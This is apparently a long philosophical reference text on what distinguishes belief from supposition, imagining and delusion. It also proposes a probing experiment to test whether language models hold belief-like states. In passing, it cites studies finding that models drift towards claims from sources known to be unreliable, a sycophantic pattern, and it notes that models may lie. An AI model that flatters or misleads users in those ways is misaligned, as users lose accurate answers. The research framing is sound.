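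In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues reported in 1990, participants learned the meanings of unfamiliar words from statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal showing whether it was true or false. When a second task interrupted them at that point, they were more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. In 1993 Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone had people read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, readers who had to search for digits at the same time recommended much longer prison sentences than those who only had to read.

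Later experiments found limits to the effect. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov reported in 2005 that it did not appear when knowing that a statement was false was itself informative. For example, learning that a man does not own a television tells you something about him. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people who knew something about the subject could reject false statements even while distracted. Participants in Gilbert's experiments had little to check the statements against.

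His results have another explanation. An interrupted reader may remember the statement but forget the label "false". She may then treat the statement as true because most of what people tell her is true, not because she believed it when she first understood it.

If Gilbert is right, even a planner who supposes that a bridge is closed believes it for a moment. Evidence would then play no part in how a belief first forms, and belief and supposition would differ only in what happens afterward. This would refute the view that evidence must control the formation of every belief, but not the view that evidence need only be able to remove a belief later.

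### Delusion and the capacity to respond

Delusions seem to resist removal too. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines them partly as beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. People with the Capgras delusion think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and people with the Cotard delusion think that they are dead. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, describes a patient who claimed that his own hand was his doctor's. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a man with three arms must have three hands.

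Some philosophers hold that belief must respond to evidence and conclude that delusions aren't beliefs. Others, including Lisa Bortolotti, hold that delusions are beliefs and conclude that belief need not respond to evidence. In *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, Bortolotti argues that an interpreter calls a belief "delusional" when it seems central to the speaker's identity but strikes the interpreter as implausible and unshakeable, whether or not the speaker is a patient.

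Flores rejects the assumption, shared by both sides, that delusions do not respond to evidence. In her view they do, in the sense that patients have the capacity to revise them rationally. A runner who is able to cover ten kilometres in under forty minutes may still often fail to do so because she is tired, injured or unmotivated. Similarly, a patient may be able to respond to evidence while other factors, which Flores calls masks, stop him from doing so.

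She gives several kinds of evidence for this:

- Patients try to fit counter-evidence into their view. A woman who said she was dead admitted that she could feel her heart beat, agreed that other dead people couldn't, and concluded that her case was unique.
- Some understand how their claims look to others. A man with Capgras syndrome who said he had two families called this "unbelievable" and said he would find such a story hard to accept from anyone else.
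- Some avoid evidence. Esmé Weijun Wang, who has written about her own Cotard delusion, came to avoid proof that she was alive. Flores argues that there would be little point in avoiding evidence that could not change one's mind.
- Some give the delusion up. A patient known as LU said she was dead, and her doctors asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead. She answered that her grandmother's eyes were closed and she didn't move. LU conceded that she herself was moving and talking, became less certain, and seemed to have recovered within a week.
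- Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient test the delusion against evidence, has small to medium effects on average.

Flores then explains why the capacity so rarely succeeds. A person with the Capgras delusion can still recognise his wife's face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it, so each time he sees her, he experiences again that something is wrong. Giving up the delusion would leave that experience unexplained and force him to admit that something is seriously wrong with his mind. Patients with delusions also tend to accept far-fetched explanations more readily than most people, which gives them more ways to explain away counter-evidence.

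These pieces of evidence differ in strength. Someone might avoid evidence because it is distressing, even if it couldn't change his mind. LU might have recovered that week without the conversation. The therapy is better evidence, since it works by getting patients to assess evidence, but it fails with many of them. Flores attributes the failures to masks, but if a mask can explain any failure, no result could count against the claim that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence. She therefore needs to identify the mask independently of the failure and show that the patient responds once it is gone. Training patients to notice their own reasoning biases comes close to such a test, and she reports that it helps.

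### Delusions and self-deception as imagining

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft hold that delusions are imaginings. In Currie's version, a patient who says that an impostor has replaced his wife is imagining this and mistakes the imagining for a belief. This would explain why the thought persists despite evidence against it, and why many patients carry on much as before. We would expect someone convinced that his wife had disappeared to look for her.

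But patients often act on their delusions. Flores cites a review of 260 Capgras cases in which 18% of patients had attacked the supposed impostor. People with delusions also defend them with reasons and suffer because of them, which is easier to explain if they believe what they say. Even so, some delusions may not be beliefs. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, two leading defenders of the view that delusions are beliefs, don't claim that all of them are.

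Tamar Gendler makes a similar proposal about self-deception, which *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* examines. An oncologist ignores his own obvious symptoms of cancer and changes the subject when his family raises them, but he writes farewell letters and drafts a will. According to Gendler, he believes that he is ill and pretends to himself that he isn't. She argues that belief is sensitive to reality and that his conviction that he is healthy plainly isn't. The paper objects that this confuses the kind of state a belief is with how well a particular belief was formed, and cites Velleman's example of a man who thinks he is Napoleon. The oncologist is a better case for Gendler than a deceived husband who never prepares for a divorce, because the oncologist's letters show that he still believes the truth.

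### Whether a belief must be revisable

Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues for a limit on how far a belief can resist evidence:

1. Anyone who believes that p, and has strong and undefeated evidence that p is false, is rationally obliged to revise the belief, unless some other obligation outweighs this one.
2. If a person is rationally obliged to revise a mental state, she is able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
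3. So anyone who believes that p and has such evidence is able to revise the belief.

The ability need not be voluntary, just as people can recognise a friend's voice without choosing to. Helton supports the second premise with the example of a person who can't read Mandarin and so has no obligation to change her mind in response to a Mandarin text, even though she could learn the language. Interference from other mental states doesn't remove the obligation. A woman who is too fond of her friend to accept that he is a thief should still revise her belief, because she has the mechanism for revising it and her fondness is interfering with it.

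Helton considers the case of Sheryl, who correctly believes that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. She then suffers a small brain lesion whose only effect is that she can't revise this view. The market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her so, and she even comes across it one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton accepts the surprising consequence that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, so her view must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

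To make this more plausible, Helton argues that someone can sincerely assert something, act on it and reason from it without believing it. Carolyn, the teenage heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire*, says that her uncle is a vampire, acts accordingly and draws conclusions from it, but the fantasy seems to be her way of coping with his abuse of her. Carolyn, however, probably also believes the truth about her uncle. Sheryl has no such second belief about the market, and it is hard to see what she could be pretending.

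Helton's argument also depends on people being able to revise most of their convictions. She considers a parallel argument that anyone who has a belief must be able to form it in response to good evidence. She rejects it because it would imply that people might have no beliefs at all if Gilbert's account of belief formation were right. By the same reasoning, she would have to give up her first premise if people turned out to be unable to revise most of their convictions. The obligation to revise therefore can't by itself establish that beliefs are revisable.

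Flores gives the same constraint a different basis in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*. She denies that all believers are obliged to revise their beliefs, since animals have beliefs and nobody blames them for failing to respond to evidence. She argues that people use the concept of belief to pick out attitudes they can hope to change by offering evidence. If Sheryl's friends say that she believes the market is on Fridays, they wrongly suggest that it is worth arguing with her. This explains why the capacity to respond to evidence matters to us, but Sheryl's friends also want to predict where she will be on Friday, and for that purpose they need to say that she believes the market is on that day.

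### Imaginings that follow the truth in a story

Imaginings can have a standard of their own. Chasid, in *A Puzzle about Imagining Believing*, takes an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton in which Greg and Eric walk through a forest and treat every tree stump as a bear. When Greg learns that a stump is in the bushes, he imagines a bear there. If the stump turned out to be a rock, he would presumably stop. Following Walton, Chasid says that imaginings aim at what is fictionally true, as beliefs aim at what is true.

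Chasid supports the comparison with a version of Moore's paradox. Within the same game, Greg can't simultaneously imagine that there is a bear in the bushes and imagine, from the inside, believing that there isn't. He can imagine one and then the other, or imagine acting like someone who expects no bear. Chasid thinks Greg can't combine them because, in imagining the bear, he already treats it as a fact of the fictional world. Chasid allows that the restriction may not apply to supposition, because people can suppose a contradiction in order to refute it.

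Greg's imagining responds to evidence about stumps. Because the players have agreed that stumps count as bears, this evidence is relevant to whether there is a bear *in the game*. A forester's assurance that no bears live in the area would be excellent evidence against what Greg imagines, but he would go on imagining it. His imagining is therefore not regulated for truth, even though he has to pay attention to real facts to keep the game going.

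Readers of fiction have to keep the two standards apart. If a detective novel reveals on its last page that the gardener did it, a reader rightly stops imagining that the butler did, even though neither man exists. *Memory of Fictional Information* notes that people also need to keep their memories of fact and fiction separate, because they plan and act on what they take to be fact. The participants who answered "compass" seem to have treated something true only in the story as true of the real world.

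### Suppositions that follow the facts

Planning is harder to explain away, because here the evidence does bear on whether the supposition is true. The planner supposes that the bridge will be closed on Monday. When she reads that the council has moved the work to Tuesday, she immediately drops that supposition and redoes her calculations for Tuesday.

She does so because she wants a plan for the closure that will actually happen. If she were trying to find out how the town would cope with a closure on the busiest day of the week, the same notice would give her no reason to change anything. But the driver needs no particular purpose for the notice to change her belief about Monday. An experimenter could therefore separate the two attitudes by keeping the evidence the same and changing the purpose.

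Flores considers someone who adopts a policy of adjusting what he imagines to the evidence. She replies that evidence acts directly on belief, whereas his imagining would follow the evidence only as long as he wanted it to. The same is true of the planner and of the pupil who tries to imagine Waterloo accurately. Motives also affect belief, as delusions show, but they do so by interfering with a response to evidence that would otherwise occur. In the planner's case, the evidence is relevant to her supposition only because of her motive.

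### Actual response, capacity and function

"Regulated by evidence" can mean that an attitude actually changes when the evidence does, that the person has the capacity to change it in response to evidence, or that whatever controls the attitude has the function of keeping it in line with the evidence. Suppose that the market has moved from Friday to Sunday, that there are notices all over town, and that six people encounter them:

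- A regular shopper reads a notice and changes her mind.
- A visitor has picked up the idea of a Friday market from a novel set in the town. She accepts that she was wrong when someone shows her a notice.
- A man with a delusion thinks that the council is hiding the Friday market from him. He explains the notices away for months, but gives up the idea in therapy.
- Sheryl can't change her view.
- A baker supposes that the market is on Fridays in order to plan her week, and redoes the plan when she reads the notice.
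- A child imagines that her dolls hold a market on the same day as the real one, and moves it to Sunday.

| Attitude | Actual response | Capacity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's view | Belief | Belief | Belief |
| Visitor's idea from the novel | Belief | Belief | Belief |
| Man's delusion, before therapy | Not a belief | Belief | Belief |
| Sheryl's view | Not a belief | Not a belief | Belief |
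| Baker's supposition | Belief | Belief, unless evidence must act directly | Not a belief |
| Child's imagining | Not a belief | Not a belief | Not a belief |

The notice only changes what is true in the child's game. It is not evidence about whether dolls hold markets, so her imagining is not a belief on any reading.

Requiring an actual response to evidence gives the worst results. The baker's supposition then counts as a belief and the delusion doesn't, which are the two problems raised for the criterion at the start. The man's attitude also becomes a belief just as he is about to give it up.

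The capacity reading handles the delusion better. It needs the further condition that evidence act directly, not through another belief or a purpose, because otherwise the baker's supposition counts as a belief. Its main problem is that it excludes Sheryl's view, which looks like a belief in every other respect.

Sheryl still has a belief because the mechanisms that produced her view have the function of keeping it in line with the evidence, even though one of them has broken. This is close to Velleman's own account of faulty beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti think a biological-function account survives their argument from fiction, because a thing can have a function it often fails to perform. But if functions come from evolutionary history, Davidson's swamp replica has no beliefs, even if it reads the notice and goes to the market on Sunday.

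Flores combines the two ideas by requiring a capacity whose function is to respond to evidence. If that function also depends on history, her account excludes both Sheryl and the replica. Without the historical condition, it would include the replica. The requirement would then concern only what a state does when relevant evidence acts on it directly and nothing interferes. An experimenter could investigate that without knowing where the state came from.

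## How supposing differs from learning and what a test must measure

If a person's opinions change after she reads a sentence, that doesn't yet show that she believes it, because merely supposing it would also change her answers. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed and a planner who supposes it is closed will both say that the ring road will probably be jammed, and they may even give the same probability. This is a problem for the obvious test of whether a state responds to evidence, which is to supply some and see what changes.

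### The same number from supposing and from learning

Let E be the proposition that the bridge is closed tonight, and H the proposition that the ring road will be jammed tonight. P(H) is the probability that a person gives to H. P(H|E), the conditional probability of H given E, is P(H and E) divided by P(E). In this town closures are rare, they nearly always jam the ring road, and it sometimes jams anyway:

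- P(E) = 0.1
- P(H|E) = 0.9
- P(H|not-E) = 0.2

Someone who knows only this should give H a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

On the standard Bayesian account, P(H|E) is how probable a person should consider H, both when she supposes E and after she learns E, if she learns nothing else that matters. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) states this as the principle that supposing an event should affect the credibility of another event exactly as much as learning it does.

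The planner who supposes E therefore answers 0.9, and so does a driver who has learned E for certain. If someone then asks what they actually expect tonight, the planner still says 0.27, because her 0.9 holds only within the supposition, while the driver says 0.9 again.

People seldom learn things for certain, however. Say the driver gets the news from a neighbour. When the bridge is closed, he says so 80% of the time, and when it is open, he wrongly says that it is closed 10% of the time. Her new opinion follows in four steps:

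1. The probability that the bridge is closed and he says so is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
2. The probability that it is open and he says it is closed is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
3. Given that he has said it, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47.
4. The probability that the ring road will be jammed is now 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.2, or about 0.53.

The last step assumes that his remark bears on the ring road only through the bridge. Hearing E from a fairly good source thus moves the driver from 0.27 to 0.53, while supposing E moves the planner to 0.9. An experimenter who took the largest change as the best evidence of belief would wrongly pick the planner.

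### Where the numbers come apart

The equality holds only if E is all that a person learns, and sometimes she can't learn E by itself. David Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, gave the example "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." Lewis thought that if the KGB could install its man as president, it could also control the news well enough to keep people from suspecting. So on the supposition that Reagan worked for the KGB, Lewis would very likely never believe it. But he couldn't have learned that Reagan worked for the KGB without coming to believe it.

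In the bridge example, a driver who hears about the closure on the radio also learns that thousands of other people have heard about it. Some of them will stay at home, so the ring road may be clearer than the planner's supposition implies.

*New surprises for the Ramsey test* (Willer 2010) uses a similar sentence, "If Sally is deceiving, I do not believe it", to argue that supposing something is not the same as adopting a possible state of full belief. A man can suppose that Sally is deceiving him and that he doesn't believe it, but he can't sensibly believe both at once, for the same reason that Moore's paradox is odd.

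People also depart from the Bayesian standard in more ordinary cases. In the first experiment by Zhao and colleagues, students viewed the cards in a 20-card deck, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. They then drew a card face down. Some saw one half of it and estimated the probability of what was on the other half. The rest saw neither half and made the same estimate "supposing that" one half showed, say, a duck. Estimates differed from the true proportion by an average of 0.09 among students who had seen half the card and 0.16 among those who only supposed. With new decks, the errors were 0.13 and 0.21.

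The third experiment was about the 1992 American presidential election. Students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) one closely contested state, given that he had won (or lost) another. Those who saw the real result for the other state gave an average of 0.64. Those who only supposed that result gave 0.53, barely above the 0.51 of a control group who heard nothing about another state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what it would be like to believe what they suppose.

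The groups had only twenty students each, but the results suggest caution in using the size of an effect to detect belief. If a subject's answers change more after a report than after an instruction to suppose, she may believe the report, or she may just be bad at hypothetical reasoning.

### The Ramsey test and the two Oswald conditionals

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in a footnote that when people argue about "If p, will q?" and are unsure about p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. Philosophers have turned this into the Ramsey test of how far to accept a conditional. One temporarily adds the "if" clause to one's beliefs, changes as little else as possible, and sees how acceptable the other clause has become. Swanson's *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* describes much the same process as the usual view of supposing,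 in which a person temporarily adds a proposition to those she accepts and reasons as she would if she believed it. Swanson thinks this view is mostly right but needs amending.

It is not right for every kind of supposing. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) adapt Ernest Adams's example about the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since we know Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot him, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

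The first supposition is in the indicative mood and works like learning. A historian who learned that Oswald was innocent would start looking for another gunman. The second is in the subjunctive mood and does not work like learning, since no discovery about Oswald would lead the historian to conclude that Kennedy was unharmed.

Conditional probability gives the wrong answer for the subjunctive case, and Lewis proposed a different rule, called imaging. Imaging uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Each world where the supposition is true keeps its probability, and each world where it is false passes all its probability to the most similar world where it is true.

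In a simplified example with three worlds, Oswald shot Kennedy in the first (probability 0.9), someone else did in the second (0.099), and nobody did in the third (0.001). Conditioning on Oswald not having shot Kennedy discards the first world and scales up the other two in proportion, so the probability that someone else did it becomes 0.099 / 0.1, or 0.99. Imaging moves the first world's 0.9 to the third world, which is the most like it apart from Oswald's shot, since adding another gunman would be a bigger change. The probability that nobody shot Kennedy becomes 0.901, and the probability that someone else did stays at 0.099.

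Both rules give 0.9 in the bridge example because a closure causes the jam, so the difference appears only when the planner reasons from the jam back to the bridge. Learning that the ring road *is* jammed raises the probability of a closure from 0.1 to 0.09 / 0.27, or about 0.33, and so does supposing that it is jammed. But if she considers what would be true if the ring road *were* jammed, the probability stays at 0.1, because jams on the ring road don't close the bridge. An experimenter who used the subjunctive here would find that the supposition had no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the subject was keeping pretence and belief apart. A fair test therefore compares learning with an indicative supposition.

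The subject must also give E a probability above zero. Otherwise the subject has no P(H|E), since its definition would require dividing by zero. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, points out that a person convinced that Oswald acted alone is in roughly this position but still accepts that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did. Arló Costa handles such cases with a more general kind of conditional probability. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing a proposition on which the subject has an open mind.

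### Credibility, discharge and spread

Even when learning and supposing give the same number, an experimenter can look for three signs that separate them.

One difference is whether the change depends on the credibility of the source. The driver's new opinion depended on her neighbour's record. If he announced closures equally often whether the bridge was closed or open, his remark would be worthless and she should stay at 0.27. The planner, however, can suppose that the bridge is closed just as fully when asked by a colleague who is always wrong about the traffic as when asked by the head of highways. Arló Costa observes that a person can look at evidence and reject it, whereas someone who supposes a thing has to accept it for the purpose. Eva and colleagues also regard this as part of what supposing is.

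But a supposition can imitate the effect of credibility, so this sign is not enough by itself. If the planner supposes that *the neighbour says* the bridge is closed, she will get 0.53 inside the supposition, and that figure would change with the neighbour's credibility. She can also suppose that a closure has a probability of 0.47. Eva and Hartmann (2020) discuss such partial suppositions in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*. The standard rule for them in the indicative case is Jeffrey conditionalization, which sets the probability of H at q × P(H|E) + (1 − q) × P(H|not-E), where q is the new probability of E. The result is again 0.53.

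Another sign is whether the change in probability lasts after the exercise or conversation that produced it. When the planner finishes her exercise, she discharges the supposition, dropping it and whatever she concluded only under it, and her probability for a jam returns to 0.27. She keeps only the conditional opinion that a closure would make a jam very likely. The driver's probability stays at 0.53 after she stops talking to her neighbour, because the end of a conversation is not evidence that the bridge is open.

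Discharging a supposition is different from retracting a report. If the neighbour calls back to say he was joking, the driver has new evidence and should return to roughly 0.27. An experimenter who ended the exercise by announcing that E was false would therefore remove either a belief or a supposition, and could not tell from the result which had been there.

The remaining sign of belief is that it affects answers and actions outside the exercise. If the driver believes that the bridge is closed, she will without being told consider this when judging whether the ferry will be crowded and whether her mother should set off early. The planner's supposition stays within her exercise, so if a stranger interrupts to ask for the quickest way to the hospital, she will send him over the bridge.

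The human cases show why an experimenter needs all three signs. A man with a delusion still accepts it after every conversation and may act on it, but hardly anything a credible person says will change his mind. A planner may move her imaginary closure from Monday to Tuesday only if the council's notice looks genuine, and then forget it when she goes home. Survival and spread indicate that someone has accepted E as more than part of an exercise, while dependence on credibility indicates that evidence influenced that acceptance.

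### A test for a language model

The test described here is this reference's own design, although it borrows parts from published experiments. The context given to the model describes an invented town and states how often the bridge closes and how often the ring road jams, with the same figures as in the example above. It then presents the sentence "The bridge is closed tonight" in one of four ways:

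- **Reliable report.** The sentence comes from a traffic service that announces 99% of closures and gives a false alarm on 1% of the evenings when the bridge is open.
- **Unreliable report.** The same sentence comes from a service that announces a closure on 30% of the evenings when there is one and on 20% of the evenings when there isn't.
- **Supposition.** The context asks the model to suppose, for a planning exercise, that the bridge is closed tonight.
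- **Fiction.** The sentence occurs in a short story set in the town tonight.

Within the report, exercise or story, the experimenter asks for the probabilities of E and H, and asks which way a resident should drive to the hospital. She then adds "The next question is about the actual situation in the town tonight" and repeats the questions. This wording ends a supposition or a story without implying that a report was only part of a game. Each question goes into a fresh copy of the context, so no answer can influence a later one.

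At every stage the experimenter also runs a truth probe on the sentence about the bridge. An ideal reasoner would answer as follows, provided that traffic in the story behaves as it does in the town:

| Presentation | E, before discharge | H, before discharge | H, after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about tonight | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Reliable report | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unreliable report | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
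| Supposition | 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Fiction | 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Researchers have tried several of these comparisons separately. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, kept a claim the same and varied the stated accuracy of its source. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, presented the same sentence either as something learned or as something someone said. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compared a source's report of a probability with an instruction to assume it.

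*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that models shift towards advice even when told that its source is no better than chance. The test therefore needs a control with a worthless source, one that announces closures equally often on all evenings, to measure how much the mere presence of the sentence shifts the model's answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that models can identify the more reliable source and still give its record little weight. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model which source is better, to distinguish a model that ignores credibility from one that has misread the figures.

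A test of discharge needs two controls. A probe reading might drift back just because more text has passed, so in some runs a neutral passage of the same length should replace the discharge. The second control concerns other evidence for the same conclusion. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) found that models often abandon an answer when one of its supports is withdrawn, even if other evidence still supports it. So in some versions the context should also report an accident on the ring road, and the model should still expect a jam after dropping the supposition about the bridge.

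The experimenter should ask for probabilities rather than a yes or no. Eva and colleagues connect the two with a threshold, so that a person accepts a proposition if its probability is high enough. With a threshold of one half, a model would answer "yes" to a jam at 0.53, 0.84 and 0.90, and much of the effect of credibility would disappear from the answers.

If the items state all the frequencies, the model can answer correctly just by doing arithmetic. A second set of items should therefore leave the frequencies out. The experimenter would first measure the model's own P(E), P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) in separate contexts, then calculate the expected answers from those.

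Probe scores are not probabilities, so only their order can be compared with the table. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. A probe that measured how well a sentence fits its context would presumably give E a high score in the supposition and the story too.

### What each account predicts

On the regulation account, the supposition and story conditions are the most revealing. The planner believes that the bridge is probably open while supposing that it is closed. If the probe reads something like belief, its reading for E should stay near the baseline even when the model answers as if E were certain within the exercise. The reading should rise in the two report conditions, and more for the better source. Strong regulation would rule out any shift for the worthless source, whereas weak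 regulation would allow one as long as credibility also made a difference.

Functional accounts also predict that a state that amounts to belief should affect advice about the route to the hospital after a reliable report but not during a supposition. A correlation between the probe reading and the advice wouldn't show that the state affects the advice, since both might depend on something else in the model. The experimenter would have to alter the activations along the truth direction and see whether the advice changed.

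The two accounts agree about some possible results and disagree about others:

| What the probe reading for E does | Regulation account | Functional account |
|---|---|---|
| Follows credibility, ignores supposition and fiction, affects the advice | Belief | Belief |
| Follows credibility, ignores supposition and fiction, doesn't affect the advice | Belief | Not a belief |
| Rises equally for every report, ignores supposition and fiction, affects the advice | Not a belief, unless something is blocking the evidence | Probably a belief |
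| Rises in all four conditions, falls back when a supposition or story ends | Acceptance in general | Acceptance in general |

The norm account makes no separate prediction about these readings, because it places the standard of truth in the concept of belief and not in the state. The test can come closest to the account by adding a step in which the experimenter reveals that the bridge was open all evening and asks whether the model had made a mistake. A subject that applied the truth norm would say that what it accepted on the reliable report was incorrect, but that the supposition was not. But people constantly draw this distinction in the text on which language models are trained, so a model could reproduce it without holding any of its own states to the standard.

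A model might also treat the entire context as a supposition. It would then work out what to say if the town existed and a service with this record had reported a closure, and its answers could match an ideal reasoner's in every row. Because the town is invented, any question about it is still part of the exercise. The experimenter could instead use a real bridge and a model that directs a haulage company's lorries, and see which way it sends them. Its decision would then have consequences outside the conversation, but she would no longer control how often the bridge closed or how reliable the reports were.

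## Whether training can give a language model states regulated for truth

On Velleman's account of belief, natural selection, education or both can design the system that regulates what a person accepts. A language model has no evolutionary history, but it is trained. A program repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its activations. If this process can design a system that regulates acceptances for truth, a language model could have beliefs in Velleman's sense. But in pretraining, the first and longest stage, the target is the next word of an existing text, whether or not that text is true.

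### The argument that pretrained models have no beliefs

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining alone does not produce beliefs. Carrying information is not enough for belief. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though snow cannot know anything. This example answers a simple argument that models do have beliefs: they can tell people that Paris is the capital of France, so they seem to know it, and whoever knows something also believes it.

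Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may do more than carry information and may really represent the world. They still deny that the states of a pretrained model are beliefs:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, though not for imagining, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. Whether an internal state of a machine learning model is defective depends on what the model's job is.
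3. A pretrained model's only job is to give each possible next word the probability that its training text supports.
4. So an internal state is defective if it makes those probabilities worse, and not simply because it is false.
5. So no internal state of a pretrained model has truth as its standard of correctness, and none is a belief.

The conclusion holds even for a model that learns to predict text by building an accurate internal picture of the world. If a simpler, inaccurate picture had predicted the text better, it would have fulfilled its function. Similarly, a planner's supposition that a bridge is closed may happen to be true, but its truth isn't what makes it a good supposition.

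### Fine-tuning, perception and selected text

Hofweber and colleagues allow three exceptions. One is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable chatbot. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher predicted ratings. Raters may reward answers for being truthful as well as for being concise or elegant. If they reward truthfulness, training can select internal states for their contribution to it, and truth can become part of what those states are for.

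Perception could have the same effect. If a model receives camera images and its internal states respond to them as a person's beliefs respond to what she sees, those states can be sensitive to how things are.

The last exception is a model whose developers choose its training text for being true. The choice matters because text that merely happened to be true would not give the model's states a new function. Oddly, this means that if two developers trained identical models on the same true text, and the first had checked every page while the second had picked the pages at random, only the first developer's model would have beliefs, even though both models would have the same weights and give the same answers. As with Davidson's swamp replica, no experiment on the models could reveal the difference.

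Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt about human feedback, because raters reward what they *think* is true. If most raters wrongly think that a bridge opened in 1932, the model will lose marks for giving the right date. Hofweber and colleagues leave this problem open and note that a similar one arises for cameras, and even for human perception. The problem doesn't seem to rule out belief, since teachers also correct children according to what they themselves think. But it is a good reason to distinguish kinds of fine-tuning. When a program scores a model's answers to sums by calculating the results, nobody's opinion about those sums affects the score.

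For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of how strong those beliefs are. When a model is asked whether p, its degree of belief in p is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, divided by the total probability of all the ways of saying yes or no. If the "yes" answers have a total probability of 0.6 and the "no" answers 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.75. They warn that this won't work for a model that can lie. It also wouldn't separate belief from supposition, since either can produce a "yes".

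### Truth as a means to prediction

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to Murray Shanahan's related argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They object that this argument infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution favoured creatures that left more descendants, whether or not they believed truths, yet people do track the truth in some domains. A model might similarly track truth because doing so helps it predict text. They call this a live hypothesis. They would count an internal representation as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used in producing the model's output.

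Hofweber and colleagues accept that an accurate picture of the world might help with prediction, but they deny that accuracy would be the picture's standard of correctness. The comparison with evolution also creates a problem for this denial. If a state took its standard only from the overall process that shaped it, the standard for human beliefs would be reproductive success, and nothing would be wrong with a false belief that led to more children. Those who hold that human beliefs have the biological function of being true must accept that a part can have a narrower standard than the whole.

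A machine built for another purpose can have parts that are supposed to be accurate. A car is for transport, but its fuel gauge is faulty if it shows a full tank when the tank is half empty, even when the error does no harm. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that engineers designed the gauge to be accurate, whereas pretraining keeps whatever improves prediction. Their second step therefore depends on whether pretraining keeps some states *because* they are accurate.

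Whether training can give a language model states regulated for truth depends on what happens when the text and the facts disagree. Suppose every book about a bridge gives its opening year as 1932, but it opened in 1934. Pretraining will treat 1934 as an error. This is like an education in which the teacher marks every answer against a textbook and never looks at the bridge. On a strict reading of Velleman's clause about education, such training designs a system to follow the text.

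But a child who had only those books would also say 1932. Her answer would express a false belief and not just report the books correctly, because she would change her mind if she saw "1934" carved on the bridge. So the origin of her answer doesn't settle whether she believes it. If training gave a model the same capacity to correct itself, the model could much more easily meet Velleman's weaker requirement that truth regulate belief to some extent.

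In people, the natural selection and education that shape the ability to form beliefs are largely separate from the experience that later supplies evidence. Training a model also stores particular claims, through the same adjustments to the weights that shape its mechanism for responding to evidence. Training might therefore produce a model that responds well to evidence in a conversation, even if the claims in its weights were stored with little regard for whether they were true.

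### Why text prediction might produce a truth encoding

Storing facts helps a model predict text, since "The capital of France is" usually continues with "Paris". It is less clear why marking whole statements as true or false would also help. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it helps because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. An author who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that marks the first claim as false can better predict the second.

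They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If false events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but they actually were 0.09% of the time. This is fairly weak support, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a truthful report that a strike did not take place would also contribute a "false" event.

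The main evidence comes from an artificial language. Each training example lists two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, so the two pairs are nearly always both true or both false.

Suppose that a network has memorised the right attributes and has to predict the last item. If it ignores whether the first pair was true, the best it can do is give the right attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, where N is the number of possible attributes. If it checks the first pair, it can give the right attribute a probability of 1 after a true pair and only 1/N after a false one. As N grows, the average improvement in prediction approaches

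H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

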